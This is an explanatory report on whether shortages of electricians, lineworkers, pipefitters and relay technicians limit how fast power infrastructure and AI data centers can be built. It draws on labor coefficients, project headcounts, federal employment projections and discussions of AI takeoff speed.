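# Skilled electrical labor as a limit on building power infrastructure

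## What is skilled electrical labor, and why might it limit how fast power can be built?

Skilled electrical labor is the work of the trades that build, connect and test the power system. Electricians and lineworkers are the best known. Power plants also need pipefitters and pipe welders, and almost every installation needs technicians and engineers to check it before it goes into service. These workers take years to train. Much of their work is field labor, meaning work done at the construction site rather than in a factory or office. If a country wants to build power plants and grids much faster than before, it needs more of these workers or ways to use fewer of them per project.

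This question matters now because data centers for artificial intelligence use a great deal of electricity, and their owners want it soon.

### From the generator to the server rack

A large power plant generates electricity at roughly 25,000 volts. A transformer raises the voltage to as much as 765,000 volts for the transmission line, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*, a course text. At thirty times the voltage, the same power needs one-thirtieth of the current. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wire loses about 1/900 as much energy. Near the customers, a substation lowers the voltage to between 4,000 and 13,000 volts for local distribution lines.

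A substation is a site where transformers and switches change voltage and route power. It also holds protection and control equipment, capacitors and voltage regulators, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. Switchgear and protection relays matter a good deal for labor. Switchgear is the set of breakers, switches and enclosures that connect, disconnect and protect circuits. A protection relay detects a fault and signals a breaker to open.

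The biggest data centers draw 100 megawatts or more and need their own substations and a direct connection to the transmission grid. *Data Center Power*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes how power moves through the building. It passes through transformers and switchgear, then through transfer switches that can change over to diesel generators if the grid fails. Batteries cover the 10 to 30 seconds the generators take to start. Distribution units then split the power among the server racks. Some operators install a complete second set of generators so that a failure doesn't interrupt the supply, and that set needs its own cabling and tests even if it hardly ever runs.

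The trades needed to build a power plant depend partly on the kind of plant. Nuclear plants and many gas plants drive turbines with steam. Pipefitters and steamfitters assemble the pipes that carry it, and pipe welders join the sections. O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, lists pipe welder as a job title within the pipefitting trade. Photovoltaic solar farms don't use steam, so they need little work from these trades.

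Electricians read technical drawings, install wiring and control systems, bend the conduit that protects the wires, and inspect transformers and breakers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* notes that new buildings are easier to work on than old ones because the wiring is still within reach. Data centers rely on electricians especially heavily. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, estimates that 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction cost goes to the electrical subcontractor. The union has a reason to favor a high estimate, and the subcontractor's bill presumably covers equipment as well as wages, so the share of *labor* that is electrical could be quite different.

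Lineworkers belong to a separate trade. They set poles and towers, string cable between them, climb or ride bucket trucks to reach equipment, and routinely work around high voltage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, utilities employ 48 percent of them and construction firms that build utility systems employ another 30 percent. Much of the trade is therefore busy keeping the existing grid running, and a utility can't send all of those workers to build new lines.

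The last group of workers does commissioning, which means testing an installation and switching it on in steps to show that it works and is safe. Protection engineers decide how the relays should respond to each kind of fault, and technicians then check that they do. The job titles in O*NET OnLine's *Electrical and Electronics Repairers, Powerhouse, Substation, and Relay* include relay technician, substation electrician and wireman. EE Power's *Substation Commissioning and Testing* describes a fairly standard order of work. The manufacturer tests the equipment before shipping, a crew tests it again after installation, and the team then checks the whole installation before and after it goes live. For protection systems, FERC (2021), the federal energy regulator, describes a commissioning plan with a task list that covers every piece of equipment. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North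 America, traced 18 to 36 percent of protection misoperations to problems that commissioning should have caught, in its *Protection System Commissioning Program Review Project* (2022).

A single project can need all of these trades. Meta is building a 4-million-square-foot data center at Holly Ridge, in rural northern Louisiana. When the union's article appeared, the utility Entergy planned three gas-fired plants to supply it, two of them on the same site. The pipefitters, lineworkers, electricians and testers all have to work in one place within the same few years, and they can't do each other's jobs.

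### Apprentices, journeymen, licenses and certifications

An apprentice is a paid trainee who works under supervision while completing set hours and classes. A journeyman has completed the training and may work without supervision. Electricians usually take four or five years to become journeymen, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. Their classes cover electrical theory, mathematics, blueprint reading and the electrical code. Lineworkers become journeymen after three or four years.

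The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016) defines a license as a government-issued credential that gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation. A certification is not required by law. It comes from a professional association or other private body and shows that its holder has the skill for a specific job, often because the person has passed an exam. People often confuse the two terms, and some states call a teacher's license a certification.

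Licensing requirements differ a lot among the electrical trades. Most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a license. Most also license plumbers, but only some license pipefitters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. Certification is optional for lineworkers, and the license they most often need is for driving heavy trucks. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that about 82 percent of workers in construction and extraction hold neither a license nor a certification.

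An employer or customer may require electrical testing technicians to be certified even where the state doesn't. The InterNational Electrical Testing Association (NETA) certifies them at several levels. According to NETA's *Technician Certification*, Level 3 requires five years of related experience, of which technical schooling can replace at most one, and a supervised two-hour exam of 100 questions. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from the experience requirement. A legislature can relax a licensing rule, but if a private contract requires certification, the customer has to agree to drop the requirement.

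### What a takeoff is, and why it would need power

In discussions of AI, a takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities, and perhaps the economy, grow far faster than before, driven by a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes such a loop mathematically and emphasizes its "generation time", the time each cycle takes. If that time stays fixed, growth can be extremely fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. A cycle that only involves writing better software might take weeks, while one that involves building a new data center and a new power plant takes years.

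Writers disagree about how to measure a takeoff. The classic measure is the time between AI that matches people at intellectual work in general and AI that far surpasses them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic output instead. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is *slow* if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be far faster than historical growth.

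Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, prefers to look at physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra asks, if AI took over all the intellectual work of science, how many years of progress at the old human pace fields like batteries and robotics would make in one calendar year. On the fast view, software improves itself to a superhuman level within months, while the physical world visibly changes little, and then produces centuries' worth of technology almost at once. On the slow view, this self-improvement doesn't speed up much until machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI. Many skeptics expect no such acceleration at all.

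How much electrical labor matters depends on which of these views is right. If the slow view is right, power construction is part of the loop, and a lack of electricians could slow the takeoff itself. If the fast view is right, the labor limit might hold for a while and then stop mattering, because the new technology would replace the trades. If the skeptics are right, a lack of electricians still matters, but as a limit on an ordinary construction boom.

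Tom Davidson's older post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, draws a related distinction between how fast AI capabilities improve and how fast AI changes the world. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of intellectual tasks to being able to do all of them, but that people would take about ten years to hand over nearly all of that work. He attributed the lag mostly to social causes, namely slow adoption, resistance from workers, and caution. Physical construction would add to that lag. Davidson and Hadshar later argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that growth in physical production would start after the growth in AI capabilities and be slower at first.

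Faster AI progress means more demand for electricity, even though AI keeps getting more efficient, because more people use it and they use it for harder tasks. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply that AI did something like fifteen times as much work, counted in tasks of fixed difficulty. Making a video or running an agent through a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. The agency expects electricity use by data centers of all kinds to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

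By contrast, the same report estimates that the extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035, because the agency expects that growth mostly in office-type services in rich countries. That seems reasonable for the future it models, in which AI makes existing jobs more productive task by task. But the estimate is a poor guide to a takeoff in which AI also runs factories and builds robots, since factories and robots use far more energy than offices do. The main disagreement is over how likely such a takeoff is.

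### When labor is the thing everyone is waiting for

A shortage of workers slows construction only if it is what is holding up the work. Economists call an input a binding constraint when having more of it would speed up construction now, because everything else is ready or could be made ready.

Adding electricians does not speed up a project that is waiting for equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a substation needs 24,000 craft-hours (hours of work by skilled construction trades) before its transformer can be installed. Twelve people each working 2,000 hours a year would finish that in twelve months. Connecting and testing the transformer takes another three months regardless of crew size, so if the transformer arrives in month 12, the substation goes live in month 15. If the transformer arrives a year late, in month 24, the substation goes live in month 27. Doubling the crew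 would finish the early work in six months instead of twelve, but the substation would still go live in month 27 because the transformer is the binding constraint.

If the transformer instead arrives by month 6, labor limits how soon the project can be finished. Doubling the crew from twelve workers to twenty-four moves the finish from month 15 to month 9.

According to the IEA, gas turbines, transformers, permits and grid connections are also holding up projects, and any of these could be the main limit instead of labor. The constraints also affect each other. When a transformer is late, the waiting crew can work elsewhere, so a shortage of equipment can hide a shortage of people. Once equipment starts arriving in quantity, every site will need its crew back. Building more factories would ease the shortage of turbines and transformers, but those factories need electricians too.

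Where labor does bind, simple arithmetic shows what could loosen it:

$$\text{capacity built per year} = \frac{N \times h \times p}{W}$$

Here $N$ is the number of workers, $h$ the hours each works in a year, $p$ the work each completes per hour, and $W$ the on-site work required per megawatt. Overtime can raise $h$ a little, but people tire. The other ways to build faster are to add workers, reduce the work done on site, and increase output per hour.

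All three have begun in a small way. The union's Baltimore local has nearly tripled its apprenticeship program to get more workers. A contractor has opened a 100,000-square-foot prefabrication shop in Frederick, Maryland, to cut the work on site by assembling and testing parts of an installation indoors before shipping them. The shop employs 120 members of the same local, so some of the hours have moved indoors rather than disappeared. Output per hour could rise with better tools, robots, or what Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed labor, in which people do physical work under detailed instructions from an AI.

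Because the terms multiply, a quarter more workers, a quarter less work needed on site and a quarter more done per hour would together slightly more than double what gets built. But workers in different trades aren't interchangeable, so the formula needs to be applied to each trade separately, and the trade with the lowest result limits how much gets built. Doubling the number of electricians, for example, won't finish a substation any sooner if it is waiting for someone to test the relays.

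## Which parts of the work need skilled people on site?

Machines already do most of the digging, lifting and pulling on a power project, while people do most of the connecting and nearly all of the testing. A project's need for skilled labor therefore depends largely on how many parts people have to connect and test.

### Substations

*PEA 3.6.d*, a planning document filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, gives crew sizes and machine use for a small substation meant to replace an old one at Mount Shasta. The crews were to work about ten hours a day.

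| Step | People | When | Main machines, hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the site | 5 | Weeks 1–6 | Backhoe 5, bulldozer 4, dump trucks 4 |
| Concrete | 5 | Months 2–3 | Concrete truck 3 |
| Steel supports | 5 | Months 6–8 | Bucket truck 4, forklift 3, crane 2 |
| Installing equipment | 4 | Months 6–10 | Crane 2, forklift 2, lift for workers 2 |
| Bus (the heavy conductors that link the equipment) | 4 | Months 6–10 | Lift for workers 5, welder 2 |
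| Testing and energization | 2 | Months 10–11 | Pickup truck 1 |

Heavy machines run for up to half the day early on. By the time the equipment arrives, the crane works only two hours a day, and people spend the rest of the day bolting, welding and connecting. The plan called for a workforce of 60 percent skilled workers, 30 percent unskilled workers and 10 percent supervisors. Separate crews can do the steel, equipment and bus work at overlapping times. Energization, connecting the installation to live voltage, can happen only after nearly everything else is done.

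Justin Nettesheim, then a graduate student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected labor hours from 14 substation projects in the upper Midwest. According to the summary in Electrical Engineering Portal's *Best practice in HV substation construction projects*, major equipment, bus and cable took 75 percent of the above-ground hours. The projects averaged about 7,500 hours, a little under four person-years, and ranged from about 1,000 to 22,000. These figures leave out foundations and other underground work, and Nettesheim chose only projects that had gone well, so a typical substation probably takes more.

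Cable work is especially hard to automate. Someone has to pull each control cable to the right cabinet, then strip, label and attach every wire. With higher-voltage cable, the worker cuts back several layers to exact lengths and fits a termination over the end. A nick or dirt can make the termination fail months later. Several crews can terminate different cables at once, but only after the equipment is in place at both ends.

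### Overhead lines

To build an overhead line, crews first clear the tower sites and, if necessary, build roads to them. A drilling machine then bores holes for the foundations. A lattice tower typically needs four holes 15 to 30 feet deep, and a tubular steel pole needs a single hole 40 to 60 feet deep, according to CPUC's *Transmission Line Construction*. Once the concrete foundations have hardened, a crane lifts the tower in sections and workers bolt them together. Helicopters lift the sections where a crane can't reach.

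Stringing the wire takes more skill. A helicopter flies a light line from tower to tower through rollers, and crews use that line to pull in a stronger rope. One machine then uses the rope to pull in the conductor while another keeps the conductor taut and off the ground. Lineworkers set the final tension and splice the conductor segments. They then go to each tower, replace the rollers with permanent clamps, and fit spacers and vibration dampers. At Mount Shasta, the wire installation crew was to be the largest of the line crews, with eight people, even though it also used the most machines.

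Because a transmission line is long, different crews can work on different stages at the same time. AltaLink's *240/500 Kilovolt Steel Lattice Transmission Line Construction*, a Canadian utility's guide, tells residents that the timing of each stage depends on where they live along the route. Crews can also build foundations far ahead of the rest of the line. In MYR Group's *Mt. Storm Case Study* (2025), a contractor describes drilling foundations much earlier than usual because the rules banned disturbing the ground in Cow Knob salamander habitat for several months.

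Work near the existing grid is harder to reschedule. One utility's bid terms, posted on the public procurement site BidNet Direct, required its line contractor to arrange all switching with the utility's operations staff and to work while two 115,000-volt circuits stayed live. If a circuit has to be shut off, the utility must schedule the outage for a time when the rest of the grid can carry the load. Extra lineworkers may shorten the outage, but they can't make it start sooner.

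### Gas plants and solar farms

PCL's *Luna Energy Facility* describes a 600-megawatt combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in turbines and uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another turbine. The contractor did the earthwork, foundations and structural work, set the large machines in place, and then installed the piping, wiring and instruments. Cranes can lift a factory-built turbine onto its foundation, but pipefitters and welders had to install about 80,000 feet (15 miles) of pipe.

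*Electric Utility Workforce Development and Decarbonization* (2022), from the power industry research institute EPRI, estimates that pipefitters work more than 15 percent of skilled construction hours at combined-cycle plants. Electricians work more than 10 percent, as do boilermakers, who build pressure vessels. Crews can build different areas of the plant at the same time, but the first firing has to wait until the fuel, cooling and control systems all work together.

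Building a solar farm involves simpler steps, repeated many times. Machines drive the steel posts and dig the cable trenches. Crews bolt on the frames and panels and plug in factory-made connectors, which takes much less training than welding high-pressure pipe. Electricians connect the rows to inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and connect the inverters to a substation. Mortenson's *Gigawatt Scale Renewable Energy Generation and Storage Facility* describes a site with 1.3 million panels and 112 wind turbines, where the contractor expects more than 4,000 craft workers at the peak.

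Crews can install panels across a huge area at once, but a solar farm can't deliver power until its grid connection is live. Mortenson's *Darden Solar + Storage* describes a 1,150-megawatt project in California that includes a 500,000-volt substation with eight main transformers and 15 miles of transmission line. Building the grid connection requires the same scarce trades as any other grid project. EPRI estimates that electricians account for nearly 30 percent of skilled hours on transmission and distribution, well above their share at power plants.

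### Data center electrical systems

Excavators dig the trenches for a data center's underground cable, and cranes set the transformers, generators and switchgear. Electricians then mount the conduit and cable trays, pull the cable, terminate it and connect the equipment that feeds the server racks. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin alone has 120 miles of medium-voltage underground cable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

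Data halls are separate rooms, so many crews can work at once. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, reports that a single building usually takes 12 to 18 months to build and has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Classet, a recruiting vendor, says the peak comes while crews are installing the electrical and mechanical systems. The workforce then shrinks to a small commissioning team, which can't show that the backup supply works until the grid connection, switchgear, batteries and generators are all in place.

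Satellite images give some idea of how long the indoor work lasts. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) records that the first building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete from above in September 2025. The building began operating almost seven months later.

### How many person-years does a gigawatt take?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published a set of labor coefficients, meaning estimates of the labor needed per megawatt. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses about 5 person-years per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of generation and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. It also estimates about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt of data center. For a 1-gigawatt data center with 1 gigawatt of new generation and transmission, the total is

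$$1{,}000 \times (5 + 6 + 0.05) = 11{,}050 \text{ person-years.}$$

The data center's electricians supply 900 of these person-years, since 1,800 hours is 0.9 person-years. The whole job would employ about 5,500 people full time for two years. The power plant's electricians would add another 600 person-years if they do 10 percent of its work, in line with EPRI's lower bound.

CSIS assumed the totals of 5, 6 and 0.05, according to its appendix, and then divided them among ten groups of workers, including managers and office staff as well as trades. For generation and transmission, it took the shares from models by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which are evidence for the split but not for the totals. For data centers, it used federal employment statistics for nonresidential building construction. That category consists mainly of general contractors, who usually hire outside electrical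 firms, so it is a weak guide to how many electricians a data center needs.

Comparing the coefficients with real projects takes care because companies usually publish headcounts. Microsoft (2026) says nearly 10,000 construction workers helped build the first Fairwater building over two years. If all of them had stayed the whole time, that would be nearly 20,000 person-years. But Microsoft (2025) expected "the new datacenters" there to take only 12.1 million hours, or 6,050 person-years, with just over 2,960 jobs at the peak. Most of the workers must have stayed for months rather than years.

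Microsoft doesn't say how many buildings the 12.1 million hours cover. Even at peak staffing throughout, that much work would take about two years, so the figure probably includes more than the first building. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings will have 737 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a facility's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, which would bring these two to 958 megawatts. Fairwater needs about 6.3 person-years per megawatt if the hours cover both buildings, or twice that if they cover only one.

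YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People*, models a much smaller, 64-megawatt data center and assumes 1.1 million hours of construction work, which is 8.6 person-years per megawatt. Small sites may need more labor per megawatt, but both comparisons suggest that the CSIS figure of 5 is a little low.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, provides a rough check on how many electricians a large project needs. Crusoe (2025), the developer, reported about 2,000 people on site daily in March 2025, and Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* later quoted a figure of about 6,000. Bernstein's *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (2026) reports that the electrical contractor's craft workforce peaked at about 1,800. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists 824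 megawatts of computing equipment, which implies about 1,070 megawatts in total, in November 2026, about 27 months after work began.

Converting peak headcounts into person-years requires the ratio of peak to average staffing, which was about 1.8 in the Wisconsin substation study and is about 2.4 in YazdanPanah's model. With those ratios, Abilene took roughly 5.3 to 7 person-years per megawatt, close to the CSIS total or somewhat above it. The electrical contractor accounted for 1.6 to 2.1 of those, around twice the CSIS figure of 0.9 for electricians. The CSIS electrician figure therefore looks too low, although some of the contractor's workers may not be electricians and the ratios come from other kinds of project.

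The CSIS coefficient of 6 person-years per megawatt looks much too high for gas plants. The builders of the 650-megawatt Alamitos plant in California logged more than 1.8 million hours over 30 months, according to ENR's *Alamitos Energy Center*. That is about 1.4 person-years per megawatt. Solar appears to need more. Smart Grid Observer reports more than 2,000 construction jobs over one and a half to three years for the Darden solar project. If 2,000 people worked the entire time, the project would take 2.6 to 5.2 person-years per megawatt, including its batteries and grid connection. And because a solar farm produces, on average, about a quarter of its rated power, supplying a data center's energy would take panels rated at several times the data center's demand.

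The transmission coefficient ignores distance. It is 50 person-years per gigawatt whether the line is 5 miles long or 200. That might cover a substation and a short connection, but it can't be right for a long line through mountains.

With Alamitos's figure for generation and Abilene's range for the data center, a gas-powered gigawatt would take about 6,800 to 8,500 person-years instead of 11,050, a drop of about a quarter or more. But the data center's electricians would rise from 900 to perhaps 2,000. If electricians are the scarce trade, that increase matters more for planning than the drop in total labor.

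The rule of thumb in the Philadelphia Fed's *Planning for Data Center Development* is much further off. It gives 0.7 to 2.0 workers on site per megawatt at the peak, while Abilene had nearly six.

### Why 45 to 70 percent of the cost isn't 45 to 70 percent of the hours

The 45 to 70 percent figure from the electrical workers' union, IBEW, is the electrical subcontractor's share of construction cost. Much of that share can be for equipment, engineering and profit. The figure is easily mistaken for a share of the work, as when Classet cites it to explain why electricians dominate the site.

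Suppose a data center costs $1 billion to build, and $500 million of that goes to the electrical subcontractor. If the subcontractor spends $150 million on site labor and the other contractors spend $250 million, electricians earn 37.5 percent of site wages. If they earn more per hour than the other workers, they work less than 37.5 percent of the hours.

At Abilene, 1,800 of about 6,000 people were electrical workers, or about 30 percent, though the two counts may come from different months. The electrical contractor's factory subsidiary made 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure, so the owner pays for that labor but it isn't done on site. The subcontractor's share of the cost also depends on who buys the equipment. If the owner orders the switchgear directly, that share shrinks, but the installation work stays the same.

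### The scarcest trade sets the pace

To find the limit that labor sets, divide the hours each trade has available in a year by the hours it needs per megawatt. The smallest result is the most that can be built:

$$\text{megawatts per year} = \min_i \frac{H_i}{w_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the number of hours available from trade $i$ each year, and $w_i$ is the number of hours each megawatt requires from that trade. The following numbers are invented.

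| Trade | Hours available per year | Hours needed per megawatt | Megawatts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 1,800,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Pipefitters | 960,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Lineworkers | 300,000 | 250 | 1,200 |
| Relay technicians | 20,000 | 40 | 500 |

This region can build only 500 megawatts a year because it has just ten relay technicians. Doubling the number of electricians by hiring 900 more would not raise that limit. With ten more relay technicians, the region could build 800 megawatts a year, and the number of pipefitters would then be the limit.

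The formula assumes that every hour is available where and when a project needs it, but a region can have enough hours over the year and still run short for a few months. YazdanPanah tested whether a typical Midwestern labor market could staff the 64-megawatt data center. At the average staffing of about 300 workers, only ironworkers and insulation workers fell below the benchmark of 50 potential candidates per job. At the peak of 750, electricians, pipefitters, millwrights and several other trades also came under pressure.

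## How large is the shortage of electricians and lineworkers?

No agency measures the shortage of electricians directly. The federal government counts how many people work as electricians and projects how many will in ten years. Think tanks, trade associations and AI companies forecast how many more the AI boom will need. Pay and construction schedules give indirect evidence. Based on these sources, the shortage appears acute around the largest sites but, so far, small nationwide.

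### How many there are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 821,000 electrician jobs and 131,900 lineworker jobs in 2025. It expects both trades to grow by about 10 percent by 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 896,900 | +9.2% |
| Lineworkers | 131,900 | 145,500 | +10.3% |
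| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 510,600 | 545,200 | +6.8% |
| Powerhouse, substation and relay repairers | 20,900 | 22,900 | +9.7% |
| Boilermakers | 10,200 | 10,100 | −1.8% |

The previous projections started from 818,700 electricians and 127,400 lineworkers in 2024. The new ones raise the expected ten-year gain in lineworker jobs from 8,400 to 13,600. The expected gain for electricians fell slightly, from 77,400 jobs to 75,900, even though the bureau now names AI's demand for electricity as a main reason the power industry will grow.

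Other counts of electricians differ, mostly because they include different people. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers found 742,580. It excludes the self-employed, who hold about 7 percent of electrician jobs and often wire houses. Leaving them out explains around three-quarters of the gap. Data USA's figure for 2024 is higher, at 913,549. It comes from a census survey in which people describe their own work, so it may include some whom an employer would class as helpers or technicians.

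None of these figures measures how many electricians are ready to work on a substation. Two-thirds of electrician jobs are with electrical contractors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and that category includes firms that wire kitchens and firms that wire power plants.

The number of lineworkers employed full time rose 31 percent, from 111,000 in 2022 to 145,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the government's household survey. Some of that rise is probably noise, since the series fell by 12,000 between 2021 and 2022, but it still suggests that the trade can find recruits.

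### Age and retirement

Accounts of the shortage often say that a large part of the workforce is about to retire. CSIS writes in one passage that nearly a fifth of construction workers are 55 or older and in another that a quarter are. The lower figure is closer to Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2024, when 21 percent of workers in construction, maintenance and farming occupations were 55 or older and the median age was 41.3. Data USA puts the average age of electricians at 40.5.

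Electricians also leave the labor force at a lower rate than workers overall. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 3.2 percent of electricians, or about 27,000, to leave each year, compared with 4.7 percent of all workers. The retirement rate must be lower still, because the 3.2 percent includes people who stop working temporarily, for example to study.

More electricians leave for another occupation, about 46,200 a year, or 5.4 percent. Some become supervisors or construction managers, which count as separate occupations in the statistics, so building sites don't lose all of them. But if employers could keep even a quarter of the 46,200 in the trade, they would gain about 11,500 electricians a year, more than the 7,700 a year by which the bureau expected the trade to grow.

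The number of electrician jobs is going up, despite a widely repeated claim that the trade is shrinking. IBEW Local 3, the electrical workers' union in New York City, tells its members that about 10,000 electricians retire or change careers each year while only 7,000 enter. The official estimate of departures is 73,200 a year, more than seven times the union's figure, and with jobs increasing, the number of entrants must be roughly as high. The union also gives the official growth forecast as 6 percent a year, which would expand the trade by nearly 80 percent in ten years. Official growth forecasts cover whole decades, so someone seems to have mistaken a ten-year figure for a one-year figure.

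### Why job openings don't measure a shortage

The number that news stories quote most often is the 81,000 openings a year that the bureau projected for electricians between 2024 and 2034. The figure for lineworkers was 10,700. It is easy to read these as the number of workers the country lacks, but they mean something else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* defines openings as new jobs plus the jobs that people leave by changing occupation or quitting work altogether. For electricians, the sum is

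$$27{,}000 + 46{,}200 + 7{,}700 \approx 81{,}000.$$

Ninety percent of the openings therefore come from ordinary turnover, and in a normal year people new to the trade fill nearly all of them.

The 2025–35 projections put openings for electricians at 72,700 a year, about a tenth fewer than the earlier projections did. The growth forecast barely changed, so nearly all of the drop must come from a lower estimate of how many electricians will leave the occupation. Openings don't measure a shortage, which would be unlikely to ease by a tenth in the middle of a construction boom.

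The official projections can't show a shortage because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that the labor market will be in balance. It links the supply of workers to the demand for them, so a larger labor force means more employment. Its figure of 896,900 is the number of electrician jobs it expects people to hold in 2035, and employers might want to fill many more.

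The bureau also assumes that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as they have in the past. It warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results." A takeoff would be such a case. Demand for electricians could rise far above the projection if data centers multiplied, or eventually fall far below it if robots became able to do the work.

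### Forecasts of how many more workers AI will need

CSIS has published the most detailed estimates, with three scenarios for 2030. If the AI boom ends like the dot-com boom, with investment peaking in 2025, the country needs about 63,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth. If AI spreads like the personal computer and investment keeps surging until 2028, it needs just over 100,000. In the high scenario, AI matters as much as electrification did, heavy investment continues through 2030, and the country needs about 140,000. CSIS calls these sensitivity tests, not predictions. The lowest scenario already looks out of date because data center spending is still climbing in 2026.

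A rough calculation comes close to the headline figure of 140,000 workers. In the high scenario, the country needs 50 gigawatts of new generation by 2030. The CSIS coefficients imply 11,050 person-years per gigawatt for data centers and their power supply, so 50 gigawatts would take 552,500 person-years, or about 138,000 people at a time over four years. The headline figure therefore appears to be the total workforce that AI construction would employ, without subtracting workers who become available when they finish other projects. Real projects suggest a lower labor need of 6,800 to 8,500 person-years per gigawatt, which would reduce the total to between 85,000 and 106,000 people, including managers and office staff.

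CSIS says general donations paid for the work and no sponsor funded it directly. It uses the numbers to argue for a national workforce consortium, at least 50 percent more apprenticeship capacity, and some skilled immigration.

Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association of mostly nonunion construction firms, gives much larger numbers: 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. They cover every kind of construction, including houses and roads. The association converts a forecast of construction spending into jobs, so its figures rise and fall with that forecast. Its members would benefit from a larger supply of workers, which would make hiring easier and hold down wages. Each figure also describes hiring needs for a single year, so it can differ from the CSIS number for 2030 without either being wrong.

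OpenAI has claimed that building AI infrastructure will take about 20 percent of the existing skilled trades workforce. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. The United States had about 5.75 million construction trades workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a fifth of them is 1.15 million people. Even at 8,500 person-years per gigawatt, they could build about 135 gigawatts of data centers and gas plants in a single year, well over twice what CSIS expects by 2030 in its high scenario. The claim might be reasonable if it counts everyone who spends a few weeks on a site, or if it refers to a much narrower group of trades. OpenAI has an interest in a large estimate because it wants the government to support training and speed up construction.

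### A small share of the country's electricians, but a large share of Abilene's

SynMax, a company that tracks construction from satellite images, expects about 10 gigawatts of data centers to come online in 2026. Judging by the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, each gigawatt takes perhaps 2,000 person-years of electrical work. If all 10 gigawatts were in the United States, they would need about 20,000 person-years, or one year's work from 2.4 percent of the country's electricians. Power plants and grid connections would add to that, but the share would still be small.

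Those 20,000 people don't live where the data centers are. The United States has about one electrician for every 415 people, so the Abilene area, with roughly 180,000 residents, would normally have about 430. The electrical contractor at the Stargate site in Abilene had about 1,800 craft workers at the peak. Even if every electrician in the area had worked on the site, the contractor would have had to bring in about three-quarters of its crew from elsewhere.

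A data center as large as the one in Abilene would exhaust the local supply of electricians in any small city, even if the country had plenty to spare. This explains the signs of shortage there. Homebuilders have lost workers to the project, so houses go up more slowly, and other workers commute long distances to reach it. The same electricians might get much more done in Dallas or Phoenix, where they could drive from home and move between several sites.

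### What has happened to pay

Pay data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show no sign of a national shortage of electricians up to May 2025, the latest month they cover. In a shortage, employers would bid against each other and pay would rise faster than in other jobs. The median electrician earned $63,190 a year, 1.3 percent more than a year earlier, while the median for all occupations rose 3.0 percent. The median for lineworkers also rose 3.0 percent, to $95,320.

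These figures have several limitations. The wage survey excludes overtime and most bonuses, which contractors in a hurry often use to pay extra. It combines employers' answers from three years, which blurs sudden changes. New apprentices also pull the median down because they start on low pay, so a trade that is recruiting quickly can show slow wage growth even when every worker gets a good raise. The figures also don't reflect the large amount of construction that has started since May 2025.

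Pay at data centers is much higher. CSIS reports that electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year, and the top of that range is more than nine out of ten electricians earn. So far the boom seems to have created some well-paid specialist jobs without raising the typical electrician's pay, which fits a local and specialized shortage better than a general one.

### Are projects running late?

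Many data centers are behind schedule, but it is rarely clear that labor is the reason. Up to half of those due in 2026 could face delays, according to an analysis by the data firm Sightline Climate reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Axios mentions limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition as obstacles.

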